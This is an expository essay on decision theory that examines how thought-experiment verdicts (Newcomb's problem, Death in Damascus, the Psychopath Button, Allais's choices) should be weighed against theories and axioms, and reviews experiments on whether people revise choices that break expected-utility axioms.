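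A different objection is that a stable pattern of judgment cannot be an error. A commenter on Leiter (2025), *Williamson "the bullet-biter"*, argues that mistakes in using language are usually occasional slips, which we can recognise as departures from competent use. If competent speakers consistently use "if" in a certain way, a theory of its meaning should explain that use instead of calling it a mistake. Williamson agrees that how we use a word helps to determine its meaning, but no meaning can make all the results of an inconsistent rule true.

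The commenter is less sure that the objection works outside the study of language, where it is harder to find people with no stake in the theories who can repeat the test. Decision theory is an intermediate case, since the verdicts about the Smoking Lesion show a stable pattern to explain but those about Newcomb's problem do not.

Someone who can accept neither the theory nor its implication that their verdict is mistaken can also suspend judgment. Another commenter imagines a geometer who doubts one of Euclid's axioms but knows of no other geometry. The geometer does not have to accept Euclid's system just because it is the best available. Likewise, a decision theorist who finds CDT and EDT equally hard to believe can wait for a better theory.

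### What would count as new data?

The complicated curve's predictions turned out to be wrong, and some verdicts about choice can be shown to be wrong in the same way. In an example from Williamson, someone draws a number from 1 to 12 at random. You win $100 if you correctly guess whether it is odd or even, and lose $100 if you are wrong. One trustworthy informant tells you that the number is 2, 4, 6 or 7, and another tells you that it is 7, 8, 10 or 12. Each statement on its own makes "even" 75% likely, so if you simply add up your reasons, you will confidently guess "even". But the only number on both lists is 7, so the right guess is "odd", and you can confirm this by looking at the number drawn.

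We cannot check a verdict about Newcomb's problem this way. Opening the opaque box shows whether the million is there, but not whether the choice was rational. Defenders of one-boxing and of two-boxing already expect one-boxers to find more money.

An obvious check for overfitting is to test the theory against verdicts about new cases, as predictivists do in logic. But if the new verdicts come from the same heuristic as the old ones, a theory that predicts them well may only be a good theory of how people judge.

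Williamson makes this point with an imaginary AI system trained on a vast number of human answers to thought experiments. The system might predict people's answers to new cases very well, but that would not show which answers are true. Greco mentions that modern AI models seem to avoid overfitting despite having enormous numbers of adjustable parameters, which might suggest that flexibility is harmless. Williamson replies that developers train these models on huge and mostly accurate data sets, and judge them by their predictions instead of by whether they help anyone understand the subject. Decision theorists have a few dozen cases and want to know why an option is rational, so the success of these models gives them little reason to think flexibility is harmless in their own theories.

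Evidence about how people reach their verdicts is more useful. For example, if some one-boxers were allowing for backwards causation, as the studies of non-philosophers suggest, they were judging a different case from the one intended.

A different method can also provide a check. Williamson rejects the old definition of knowledge partly because of Gettier's cases, but he also builds simple mathematical models of belief and finds that the definition makes knowledge an artificial category, which nobody would have picked out for any other reason. The models could have supported the definition, and they do not depend on anyone's verdict about a stopped clock. When decision theorists amend CDT or EDT to deal with a counterexample, they can similarly work out what the amendment implies for ordinary choices about money, medicine or insurance. If it recommends bad choices there, they have a reason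 to doubt it that is independent of the counterexample.

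## What can thought experiments show about a decision theory?

Decision theorists have repeatedly amended their theories in response to strange cases. Newcomb's problem and the Smoking Lesion came first, and moved many philosophers from EDT to CDT. As *Egan and Agents* points out, people judge medical cases more confidently than they judge Newcomb's problem. In one from Huw Price, a pre-migraine state makes people eat chocolate and later gives them a migraine, so Coco, who loves chocolate, gains nothing by giving it up. David Lewis complained that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational", because it favours avoiding an act that would be bad news even if it does no harm. Philosophers later found cases in which CDT seemed to go wrong.

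### Death in Damascus

Allan Gibbard and William Harper described the first of these cases in the paper that set out CDT. A man in Damascus learns that he has an appointment with Death. He can stay or go to Aleppo, and will live only if Death looks for him in the city he doesn't choose. But Death is good at predicting where people will be, so whichever city the man chooses, he has evidence that he would be safer in the other.

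*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) makes the prediction certain to be right and adds a cost of $1,000 for fleeing. Suppose the traveller values her life at $1,000,000, and let *q* be her credence that Death will be in Damascus. CDT's formula gives:

Stay: (1 − *q*) × $1,000,000

Flee: *q* × $1,000,000 − $1,000

CDT favours fleeing if *q* is above 0.5005. If the traveller expects to stay, *q* is close to 1, so CDT favours fleeing. Once she plans to flee, *q* drops close to 0 and CDT favours staying. EDT avoids this reversal and favours staying, because she dies either way and staying saves $1,000. FDT also favours staying.

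One response uses ratifiability, which Richard Jeffrey introduced to help EDT. An option is ratifiable if it still looks best assuming one will choose it. In Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable. In Damascus, choosing either city is not ratifiable, but tossing a coin can be. If fleeing carries no penalty and Death cannot predict the toss, someone who has decided to toss has no reason to prefer either city. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats ratifiability as a partial solution because it doesn't settle what to choose when no available option is ratifiable.

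### The Psychopath Button

It is hard to say what the man in Damascus should do, but in Andy Egan's 2007 case one option seems clearly wrong. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he is confident that only a psychopath would press it, and he would much rather live among psychopaths than die. Egan concluded, "It's irrational for Paul to press."

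To see why CDT disagrees, suppose that refraining has utility 0, and that pressing has utility 10 if Paul is not a psychopath and −90 if he is. His credence that he is a psychopath is 91% on the assumption that he presses and 1% on the assumption that he refrains. He thinks there is a 5% chance that he will press, so his present credence that he is a psychopath is 0.05 × 0.91 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.055. The two theories value pressing as follows:

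CDT: 0.945 × 10 + 0.055 × (−90) = 4.5

EDT: 0.09 × 10 + 0.91 × (−90) = −81

CDT uses the 5.5% probability that Paul is a psychopath because pressing the button does not turn him into one. But if he is one, pressing kills him, and by pressing he would learn that he very probably is. *Egan and Agents* turns Lewis's ostrich complaint against CDT, because here the follower of CDT ignores news about what his own act will cause.

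Paul's case is harder for CDT than Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's problem, someone who learned what was in the opaque box would still do better by taking both boxes, whatever they learned. But if Paul learned that he was a psychopath, then under CDT he should not press the button.

### Letting Paul think again

Defenders of CDT reply that Paul should not act on his first calculation. If it inclines him to press, that inclination is evidence about him, and he should calculate again.

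| Paul's credence that he will press | Credence that he is a psychopath | CDT's value for pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 9 |
| 5% | 5.5% | 4.5 |
| 10% | 10% | 0 |
| 50% | 46% | −36 |
| 100% | 91% | −81 |

Below 10%, CDT favours pressing, and above 10% it favours not pressing. He ends up at 10%, where the options tie. Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce argued that rational deliberation in such cases can end with probabilities for the options rather than a choice between them. They accept that Paul may regret whatever he then does. Arntzenius thinks this regret counts against the rationality of the choice, and Joyce denies it. Wolfgang Schwarz likewise says that CDT would leave Paul undecided and unsure whether he is a psychopath.

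So CDT does not simply recommend pressing. But if the options tie, CDT gives Paul no reason to prefer refraining, while the intuitive verdict was that he has a very good one. Arif Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood also object that deliberation should end in a choice.

J. Dmitri Gallow and David Barnett proposed treating ratifiability as a matter of degree. For each of two options, we assume the agent chooses it and calculate how much better it does than the other would have done. If Paul presses, pressing does 81 worse than refraining would have done, and if he refrains, refraining does 9 worse than pressing would have done. The rule favours refraining because −9 is higher than −81. It also favours taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem ($1,000 against −$1,000) and staying in Damascus (−$999,000 against −$1,001,000).

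That is a good record for a rule with nothing to adjust between cases. The rule also has a rationale apart from its verdicts, since it tells agents to choose what they would have least cause to regret. But Jack Spencer argues that the rule sometimes forbids an option that the agent will in fact take and that has better prospects than any other. *Cheating Death in Damascus* instead offers FDT as a solution to the counterexamples against both older theories.

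Ahmed (2010) argues in *Smokers and psychos* that Egan's cases give us no reason to amend CDT, because they do not refute it if Newcomb's problem does not already do so. A two-boxer who is troubled by Egan's Psychopath Button case can reply that learning that Paul is a psychopath would reverse CDT's advice, whereas learning what is in the opaque box would not.

### Betting on the past

In one of Ahmed's own cases against CDT, you are certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything you do. You must either raise your arm or leave it down, and what you win depends on whether yesterday's state of the world, together with the laws, guarantees that you leave it down.

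| | Guaranteed to stay down | Not guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Raise arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Leave arm down | $1 | −$10 |

You cannot affect the past or the laws of nature, and raising your arm pays $9 more than leaving it down whether or not they guarantee that it will stay down, so causal decision theory (CDT) favours raising it. But you know before you choose that you will lose $1 if you raise it, because then nothing guaranteed that it would stay down, and that you will win $1 if you leave it down.

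In a second case, you are confident that L is true and that, if it is, it is a deterministic law of nature. You score 1 for asserting a truth and 0 for asserting a falsehood, so it seems obvious that you should assert L. Under CDT, we usually hold the past fixed when working out what would happen if you acted differently. Suppose L is true and you are about to assert it. Given L, the past allows only your asserting it. So if you had denied L with the same past, L would have been false and your denial true. On CDT's formula, denying L therefore does at least as well as asserting it.

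One could hold the laws fixed instead and let the past differ slightly. This gives the right answer in both cases, but Kment shows in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* that a small change to the first bet brings the problem back. He concludes that CDT is wrong about why causation matters. On his view, we should ask how likely a good outcome is, assuming that we do the act, that everything our decision cannot affect stays as it actually is, and that the act is compatible with those facts.

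This approach agrees with CDT when the facts your choice doesn't affect leave that choice open. When those facts settle the choice, as in Ahmed's bet, you can assume that you raise your arm only by assuming that the past was such that you would, so the approach agrees with EDT. Someone unsure which situation they are in should take a weighted average of the values the two theories assign.

In Newcomb's problem with a 99% reliable predictor, EDT favours one box by $979,000, while CDT favours two by only $1,000. The average therefore favours one box even when EDT has very little weight. On the simplest reading, that weight is just the agent's credence that unaffected facts settle the choice, so a credence of about 0.1% is enough. Kment accepts that he disagrees with CDT about some versions of the problem, and argues on independent grounds for restricting the dominance principle. He does not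 claim to have dealt with Egan's cases.

### How to disarm a counterexample

A theory's defenders can deny that it gives the bad verdict, rather than amend the theory. The tickle defence of EDT does this for the Smoking Lesion. In the version with a gene, EDT gave smoking a value of −7 and abstaining −2. Suppose the agent notices a desire to smoke, and this alone raises their credence in getting cancer to 0.8. Abstaining is then no longer evidence that they will avoid cancer, so its value falls to −8. Smoking stays at −7, and EDT favours it.

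Ellery Eells developed the defence into a general argument. He argued that a rational agent's beliefs and desires cause the choice, and that the predictor or the lesion is connected with those same beliefs and desires. An agent who knows them learns nothing more about the prediction or the lesion from the choice itself. Eells concluded that EDT favours taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem too.

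The tickle defence assumes that agents know themselves very well. Lewis objected that some agents do not know their own desires, and that a decision theory should give them good advice too. Paul Horwich added that agents might know their desires but not how those desires lead to a choice. Eells replied with a version in which agents learn about themselves as they deliberate. Simon Huttegger, who has developed this approach further, notes that EDT and CDT may still disagree if the predictor knows more than the agent about how the agent decides. So the tickle defence saves EDT from some versions of the Smoking Lesion, perhaps including the most realistic ones, but it does not show that EDT and CDT always agree.

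In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) object to a different use of Newcomb's problem. They think Lewis was right that EDT recommends managing the news, but that one-boxing does not show this. FDT also recommends one-boxing, because the predictor's forecast depends on the agent's decision procedure, and that reason has nothing to do with avoiding bad news. Isaacs and Levinstein therefore looked for a case in which only EDT goes wrong.

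In their case, kidnappers toss a fair coin and will torture John if it lands tails. He first spends two rounds in a cell. In each round, a light flashes red or green. The chance of red is 90% if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that any later light is red too. After each round, his captors erase his memory of it. John knows that he will make the same choice every time he sees red. He now sees a red light.

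Paying does nothing about the torture, and under both CDT and FDT, John should keep the dollar. But if he does not pay, his credence in torture is 90%. If he is someone who pays, he may have rigged the red light himself, so it is weaker evidence of tails. With these chances, and giving equal weight to each red light he might be seeing, his credence in torture is about 87%. Since he cares far more about torture than about a dollar, he should pay under EDT.

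This is a better test of Lewis's charge than Newcomb's problem, but it depends on a disputed view of evidence. Some philosophers hold that when John sees red *now*, he learns only that he sees red at least once. He sees red at least once in the same circumstances whether or not he is someone who pays, so his credence in torture is about 84% either way, and under EDT he should also keep the dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge this reply, but they point out that the view behind it has an unwelcome consequence. Suppose that each green flash were replaced by the sequence green, green, red, and each red flash by green, red, red. John would be certain to see both colours at some point, so on this view he would learn nothing about the coin from the flashes.

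A counterexample can also fail because the story is incomplete. In Neal's 2026 analysis, the answer to Newcomb's problem depends on both how the predictor works and what the participant knows. In one of his examples, 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. The predictor forecasts one box for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 14% or so of the larger one. These forecasts are correct for 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers.

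A participant who does not know which group they are in can treat their own choice as evidence about which group that is, and EDT favours taking one box. Someone who knows they are in the larger group, and knows the predictor's method, can work out that the million is there with probability 14% whatever they choose. EDT then favours taking both boxes, as CDT does. Two people who disagree about Newcomb's problem may have filled in these details differently.

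### What a case can do without a verdict

A thought experiment that fails as a counterexample may still be useful. Death in Damascus is not a very good counterexample, since few people feel sure where the man should go, but it tests whether a theory gives definite advice. Anyone can verify by calculation, without having an intuition about the case, that CDT's advice changes each time the man accepts it.

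Cases can also reveal a reason that nobody had noticed. The Button highlights the difference between news that would change which act has the best effects and news that would not. That difference exists even if Egan is wrong about what Paul should do. Kment likewise uses Ahmed's bets to find out why causation matters to choice, though he also relies on the verdicts to show that CDT is mistaken.

Cohnitz (2020), in *Thought Experiments and the (Ir-)relevance of Intuitions in Philosophy*, argues that most uses of imaginary cases do not depend on whether intuitions are reliable. Some cases only illustrate a theory. If the sun vanished, the earth would leave its orbit at once according to Newton's theory, but only after about eight minutes according to Einstein's. The case shows how the theories differ, whichever result seems more natural. Other cases are puzzles. Judith Thomson paired the two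 trolley cases to get philosophers to explain why people judge them differently. A case can also change roles, so that textbooks present as a refutation what its inventor meant as a puzzle.

Cohnitz argues that even a counterexample need not rest on intuition. Philosophers usually give reasons for their judgment about a case, and they choose judgments their opponents already share because those are the most likely to persuade. This account fits the medical cases well, since defenders of EDT mostly agree that Coco should eat the chocolate and try to show that EDT implies this. It does not fit Newcomb's problem, where the two sides share no verdict to argue from. Cohnitz also allows that some philosophers simply report an intuition, and for them it matters how far people agree.

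### How far do people agree?

Philosophers agree less about Newcomb's problem than about some other famous cases. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, the two answers were eight points apart, and 714 people skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer. By comparison, 63% of 1,736 respondents would divert the trolley and 13% would not. Of 1,642 respondents, 77% would not enter a machine that gave them a life of pleasant but unreal experiences, and 13% would.

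The evidence about Egan's case is much weaker. *Egan and Agents* reports that informal polls of philosophers without training in decision theory strongly supported Egan, but gives no numbers.

Small changes in presentation can reverse the majority on Newcomb's problem among non-philosophers. In the first study in *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, 84 of 99 participants (85%) gave the one-box answer. In the second, 61 of 92 (66%) gave the two-box answer. The second study added a sentence saying that the predicting machine used information it had collected before the show, and recruited people through a different website. It also asked participants to work out their winnings when the prediction was wrong, while the first had asked only about correct predictions.

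The researchers suspect that these extra questions mattered most, because they made people notice that the money is either already in the box or not. In their 1992 experiment, Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky had also tried to rule out backwards causation, and most participants still took one box. Neal doubts that this experiment posed Newcomb's problem, since only about a dollar was at stake and the participants may have had little time to think.

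Both of the newer studies excluded most of their participants (244 of 343 in the first and 228 of 320 in the second), usually for failing comprehension or attention checks. The remaining participants are more likely to have understood the question, but they may not be typical of people in general.

It is also hard to tell which theory a one-boxer's answer supports. Dilip Ninan has argued that people faced with Newcomb's problem should give some small credence to the idea that their choice affects the money. With the usual prizes, CDT favours taking one box once that credence passes 0.1%. So a one-boxer may be following CDT but doubting the stipulation that the choice can't affect the money.

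Two-boxers' answers are also hard to interpret. Joyce holds that a follower of CDT should take the extra $1,000 but would be glad to learn that they had refused it, because refusing is a sign of being rich. The researchers asked participants to imagine waking up the next day with no memory of their choice, and to say which choice they would prefer to learn they had made. In the second study, 56 of the 61 two-boxers hoped to learn that they had taken the $1,000. They made the choice that CDT recommends, but apparently without drawing the distinction that Joyce uses to defend it.

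## When a verdict conflicts with an axiom, which should give way?

Defenders of standard decision theories can appeal to general arguments as well as verdicts about particular cases. The most famous of these arguments are representation theorems, which rest on axioms about preference. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz criticizes Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who developed functional decision theory (FDT), for overlooking such arguments. Schwarz had refereed a paper of theirs for a philosophy journal and objected that they wrote as if the standard theories rested only on brute intuitions about cases. Schwarz asked which of the axioms they reject.

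CDT and EDT both have such theorems, so the theorems support only the practice the two theories share, ranking options by expected utility. But even that practice conflicts with some verdicts that many people find compelling. The French economist Maurice Allais produced the best-known conflict in 1952.

### What a representation theorem proves

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published an early theorem of this kind in 1947. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, sets out a version based on work by Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage. It concerns a person's preferences among lotteries with known probabilities, and it has three axioms:

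- **Ordering.** The person can compare any two lotteries, and their preferences are transitive.
- **Continuity.** If they prefer X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between X and Z is worse than Y.
- **Independence.** If they prefer X to Y, they also prefer a gamble that gives X with probability *p* and otherwise Z to a gamble that gives Y with probability *p* and otherwise Z.

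According to the theorem, a person's preferences satisfy all three axioms if and only if we can assign utilities to the prizes so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

An example shows how the axioms produce the utilities. Suppose someone prefers a car to a bicycle and a bicycle to nothing. We assign the car a utility of 1 and getting nothing a utility of 0. By Ordering and Continuity, some chance of winning the car, and otherwise getting nothing, is as good to them as the bicycle. If that chance is 30%, the bicycle has a utility of 0.3.

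Suppose they are now offered a lottery with a 20% chance of the car, a 50% chance of the bicycle and a 30% chance of nothing. By Independence, they won't mind if we replace the bicycle with a 30% chance of the car. The lottery then gives them a 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.35 chance of the car, which is also its expected utility. So they should prefer the lottery to a bicycle for certain.

This argument assumes that people treat a lottery whose prizes are lottery tickets as equivalent to a single lottery with the same overall chances. Mongin notes that most early theorists built this assumption into their mathematics instead of stating it as an axiom.

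Savage proved a more ambitious theorem in 1954, deriving both probabilities and utilities from preferences without assuming that the agent knows any probabilities. In place of Independence he used an axiom he called P2. If two acts have the same outcome in some states of the world, P2 requires that the agent's preference between them not depend on what that shared outcome is. P2 and Independence are not mathematically equivalent, though Mongin finds that people in the early debates often treated them as equivalent.

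### The Allais choices

In May 1952, during a lunch break at a conference in Paris, Allais asked Savage to make two hypothetical choices. This is a common version in dollars:

| | $5 million | $1 million | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Choice 1:** A | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| **Choice 2:** C | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| D | 10% | 0% | 90% |

Many people choose A over B because they don't want to risk losing a certain million. They also choose D over C because 10% and 11% feel about the same and five million is much more than one.

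No assignment of utilities fits both answers. Write *u*(5), *u*(1) and *u*(0) for the utilities of $5 million, $1 million and nothing. Preferring A to B requires:

*u*(1) > 0.10 *u*(5) + 0.89 *u*(1) + 0.01 *u*(0)

Subtracting 0.89 *u*(1) from both sides gives:

0.11 *u*(1) > 0.10 *u*(5) + 0.01 *u*(0)

Preferring D to C requires:

0.10 *u*(5) + 0.90 *u*(0) > 0.11 *u*(1) + 0.89 *u*(0)

Subtracting 0.89 *u*(0) from both sides gives:

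0.10 *u*(5) + 0.01 *u*(0) > 0.11 *u*(1)

This contradicts the result for A and B. The argument does not depend on how much anyone enjoys money, so Bernoulli's point that an extra dollar means less to the rich cannot remove the contradiction.

The answers break Independence. Let L be a lottery with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. A and B both give $1 million 89% of the time. The other 11% of the time, A gives $1 million and B gives L. C and D are the same as A and B respectively, except that they give nothing 89% of the time. By Independence, both choices depend only on whether the person prefers $1 million or L. Someone who prefers $1 million should choose A and C, and someone who prefers L should choose B and D.

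### Savage changes his mind

Savage gave the common answers, A and D, and so broke his own axiom. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) he admitted that he still felt drawn to them, but he had found another way to look at the problem. He imagined that someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets to settle each gamble. With the prizes above, his table looks like this:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
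|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

For tickets 12 to 100, A pays the same as B, and C pays the same as D. Savage therefore considered only tickets 1 to 11, where choosing between A and B is the same as choosing between C and D. He found that he preferred the certain million on those tickets, so he kept A, switched from D to C, and concluded that he had "corrected an error".

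Savage gave up his verdict to fit a principle, as reflective equilibrium allows. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, point out that he reasoned about the tickets and what he wanted, not from the premise that rationality required him to obey P2. The same reasoning could therefore persuade someone who had never heard of the axiom.

But Savage did assume that he could set tickets 12 to 100 aside in each choice, which is P2 applied to this case. Someone who doubts P2 in general can doubt it here too. The table makes it obvious that the two choices have the same prizes for tickets 1 to 11, but it draws attention away from whole rows, and so from the fact that A is the only option that guarantees a prize.

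### Reasons to keep both answers

Allais thought that a very prudent person could rationally choose both A and D. Mongin shows from the records of the Paris conference that Allais was making a claim about how a rational person should choose, and that the debate there was mainly about this. The choices did not become a standard tool for testing how people actually behave until the late 1970s. Most economists now remember them as evidence that people do not maximise expected utility.

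Allais and Savage may also have disagreed about how much one case can prove. In *A history of the Allais paradox*, Heukelom (2014) argues that Savage treated an axiom as a generalised characterisation, while Allais treated it as an exact claim that observations could refute directly. A single clear counterexample is therefore enough to refute an axiom on Allais's view, but on Savage's the axiom can survive some awkward cases if it is useful overall.

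The philosopher Lara Buchak later developed a theory on which the common answers are rational. In her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*, she argued that people's beliefs and desires do not settle how they should weigh a good worst case against a chance of something excellent. Two people may agree on every probability and on the value of every prize, and still reasonably differ in how much they care about avoiding the worst outcomes.

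To value a gamble on her theory, start with the utility of the worst outcome. Then add each possible improvement, multiplied by *r*(*p*), where *p* is the probability of doing at least that well and *r* represents the person's attitude to risk. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is just expected utility. A cautious person might have *r*(*p*) = *p*². If nothing has a utility of 0, $1 million has 1 and $5 million has 2, this person values the options as follows:

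A: 1

B: *r*(0.99) × 1 + *r*(0.10) × (2 − 1) = 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901

C: *r*(0.11) × 1 = 0.0121

D: *r*(0.10) × 2 = 0.02

They prefer A to B and D to C, as Allais thought a prudent person might.

Adding *r* makes the theory more flexible, so Buchak could be overfitting. But the theory still rules out some combinations of preferences. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², nobody can prefer both B to A and C to D, because the first preference requires *u*(5) to be above 2.99 and the second requires it to be below 1.21. We can also explain what *r* means without mentioning Allais, since people can care about guarantees when they choose a job or a pension. Whether this caution is rational or only common is still in dispute, but Buchak gives a reason for the verdicts besides their popularity.

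Some defenders of expected utility accept the common answers and deny that they break any axiom. Someone who turns down a certain million and wins nothing may feel terrible, so perhaps "nothing" is a worse outcome under B than under D. This removes the contradiction, but the regret has to be severe. If $5 million is worth only 1.2 times as much to someone as $1 million, they will prefer A to B only if the regret makes winning nothing worse by more than $1 million would make it better. If $5 million is worth twice as much as $1 million, the regret must be more than nine times as bad as the million is good.

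Some people may feel this regret. But if a theorist redescribes the outcomes whenever a preference breaks Independence, the axiom can be made to fit any behaviour and no longer rules anything out. The defence therefore needs evidence of the regret besides the preference itself, such as what people say they would feel.

### What people do when they see the conflict

The decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa proposed in 2010 that a way of behaving is rational for a person if they do not want to change it after seeing an analysis of it, as Dietrich and colleagues report. On this definition, choosing A and D was irrational for Savage, who changed his mind, but could be rational for Allais. The definition also lets experiments test what is rational. By contrast, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) treats the study of how people choose as separate from the study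 of how they should.

Kenneth MacCrimmon ran an early experiment of this kind, reported in *Descriptive and Normative Implications of the Decision-Theory Postulates* (1968). He gave business executives choices designed to make them violate the axioms, discussed the violations with them and let them change their answers. Subjects in such experiments often change their answers, but someone talking to an expert on decision-making may do so out of embarrassment.

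Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky (1974) used written arguments instead. Their 29 subjects made Allais's choices, read an argument against whatever they had chosen, and chose again. Few changed their minds, and breaking the axiom remained the most common response. The sample was small, however, and no money was at stake.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, credit Humphrey and Kruse with confirming this result under modern standards. Humphrey and Kruse paid their 147 subjects according to their choices. Before reading any argument, 60 subjects broke the axiom, and afterwards 61 did, but many switched in each direction. Of those first 60, 32 obeyed the axiom after reading Savage's argument. Of the 87 who had obeyed it at first, 31 read Allais's argument and switched to the pair of answers he defended.

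Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether people wanted to follow the axioms before anyone showed them a conflict. Their 110 laboratory subjects, mostly undergraduates, went through three stages:

1. They saw several general rules, including Independence, with coloured circles standing for unknown lotteries. For each rule, they decided whether to let it make a choice for them or to choose for themselves.
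2. They chose between real lotteries, many of them taken from earlier experiments in which people had broken the rules.
3. They saw each conflict between a rule they had selected and their own choices. They could drop the rule, change their choices, do both or do nothing.

To check whether people would accept any rule they were shown, Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the opposite of each axiom. The opposite of Independence, for example, implies that someone who prefers X to Y should prefer the gamble containing Y to the one containing X. In the laboratory, 83% of participants selected Independence and 14% selected its opposite. But three quarters of those who selected Independence then broke it at least once.

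A shorter online experiment with 500 people concentrated on Independence. The table shows what people in each experiment did about their conflicts.

| Rule | Conflicts | Left as they were | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% | 3% |
| Its opposite, laboratory | 29 | 38% | 28% | 24% | 10% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 40% | 24% | 31% | 5% |
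| Its opposite, online | 216 | 41% | 22% | 31% | 6% |

The six axioms tested in the laboratory did better as a group. People changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47% of conflicts and dropped the axiom in only 13%. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations are often mistakes by people's own standards. One of the six, branch independence, is the rule that Allais's choices break most directly. It requires that a preference between two gambles stay the same when we replace their shared part with something else. There were only 22 conflicts with this rule. People changed their choices in 55% of them, and nobody simply dropped the rule.

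Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data one axiom at a time. They found evidence that people regard violations as mistakes for only two of the six axioms: transitivity and a rule that an option chosen from three should also be chosen over either of the others alone. They found no such evidence for Independence or branch independence. They suggest people may not recognise violations of the more complicated axioms even when someone points them out.

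Herweg and colleagues suspected that the absurd opposite rules had made the real axioms look better than they were. They left out the opposites and displayed the lotteries so that subjects could more easily see why someone might break an axiom. They also let all 237 of their main subjects revise their answers, including those who had never endorsed the axiom in question. At the start, 40% endorsed branch independence, compared with 82% in the earlier experiment.

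They tested four axioms, though not Independence itself. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the axiom and obeying it, and as intentional if the person rejected the axiom and kept breaking it. About 70% of the violations that fit either category were intentional.

### Does changing one's mind support the axiom?

Someone who gives up a choice to fit an axiom may have seen a good reason for the axiom, or may just like to be consistent or trust whoever wrote the rule. The online results suggest that such motives matter, because people changed their choices to fit Independence and its opposite equally often, though nobody thinks rationality requires the opposite. Humphrey and Kruse's study raises a similar doubt, since Allais's argument also persuaded many of its subjects. If every change of mind were evidence for the view adopted, both sides would have gained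 support.

People who seem to think more carefully do not clearly favour the axiom either. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment, subjects took a test made up of questions whose obvious answers are wrong. Below-average scorers changed their lottery choices to fit Independence in 36% of cases and dropped it in 17%. For above-average scorers, the figures were 27% and 30%. The researchers warn that this correlation is hard to interpret, but it does not support the idea that clear thinkers end up agreeing with Savage.

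As Dietrich and colleagues note, we can learn that someone's preferences break a requirement of rationality without learning which preference to correct. Savage gave up D and kept A, but he could also have satisfied P2 by keeping D and switching from A to B. He kept A because he preferred the certain million given tickets 1 to 11, a preference that P2 did not require.

Gilboa's proposal avoids some of these problems by making rationality relative to each person. But it counts people as rational even when they keep a choice only because they misunderstood the analysis. By this standard, someone who commits the gambler's fallacy and is not persuaded by an explanation of probability would be rational to keep betting that way. Gilboa could require people to understand the analysis, but researchers would then need a way to test understanding other than checking whether people agree with the analysis.

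One of the lottery pairs used by Herweg and colleagues shows what is missing. Each column is a possible state of the world, with its probability at the top:

| | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20% chance of €30, but the chance of €9 is 42% in lottery 1 and 38% in lottery 2. Judged by the chances of each prize, lottery 1 is better, and an axiom called first-order stochastic dominance requires people to choose it. But in the last column, someone who chose lottery 1 gets nothing and knows that lottery 2 would have paid €30.

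About half the subjects broke this axiom at least once, and intentional violations were about as common as mistakes. If refusing to change one's mind made a choice rational, all the intentional violations would be rational. It seems more relevant to ask whether avoiding regret is a good reason to accept a lower chance of winning. Two people could stick with lottery 2, one because they had considered this question and the other because they had misread the table.

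Mongin recommends studying people's reasons as well as their choices, as some of Allais's followers tried to do in the 1970s. Researchers would first use subjects' reflective judgments to identify the rational ones, and then see which decision rules those subjects accept. This would be more informative than counting revisions, but the result would depend heavily on how researchers identify rational subjects. If they require subjects to accept Independence, they have assumed the answer. If they require only that subjects understand the probabilities and can explain their choices, they may well find that some rational people accept Independence and others reject it.

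### What the theorems leave open

Since von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms hold exactly when someone maximises expected utility, their theorem can be used to argue from the axioms or against one of them. Savage's supporters start from the axioms and conclude that nobody should choose both A and D. Allais's supporters start from the verdict that choosing both is reasonable and conclude that rationality does not require one of the axioms. Both arguments are valid, so the theorem does not settle whether to reject the verdict or an axiom.

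Stating the axiom makes the disagreement much easier to examine. People who could only say that expected utility seemed right or wrong can now argue about whether to ignore an outcome that two options share. Savage has a strong reason for ignoring it, since tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option you choose. Allais and Buchak answer that a guarantee depends on every ticket at once, so you can't judge its worth by looking at the tickets separately. Neither the axiom nor the verdict should win merely because it is an axiom or a verdict.

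Some axioms are also less plausible than Independence, and are included partly because the proofs need them. Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, distinguishes axioms of coherence, such as transitivity and Independence, from axioms of structure. Anyone who maximises expected utility must satisfy the coherence axioms. The structure axioms require people to completely rank a domain of options, and in every version of the proof the domain must be infinite.

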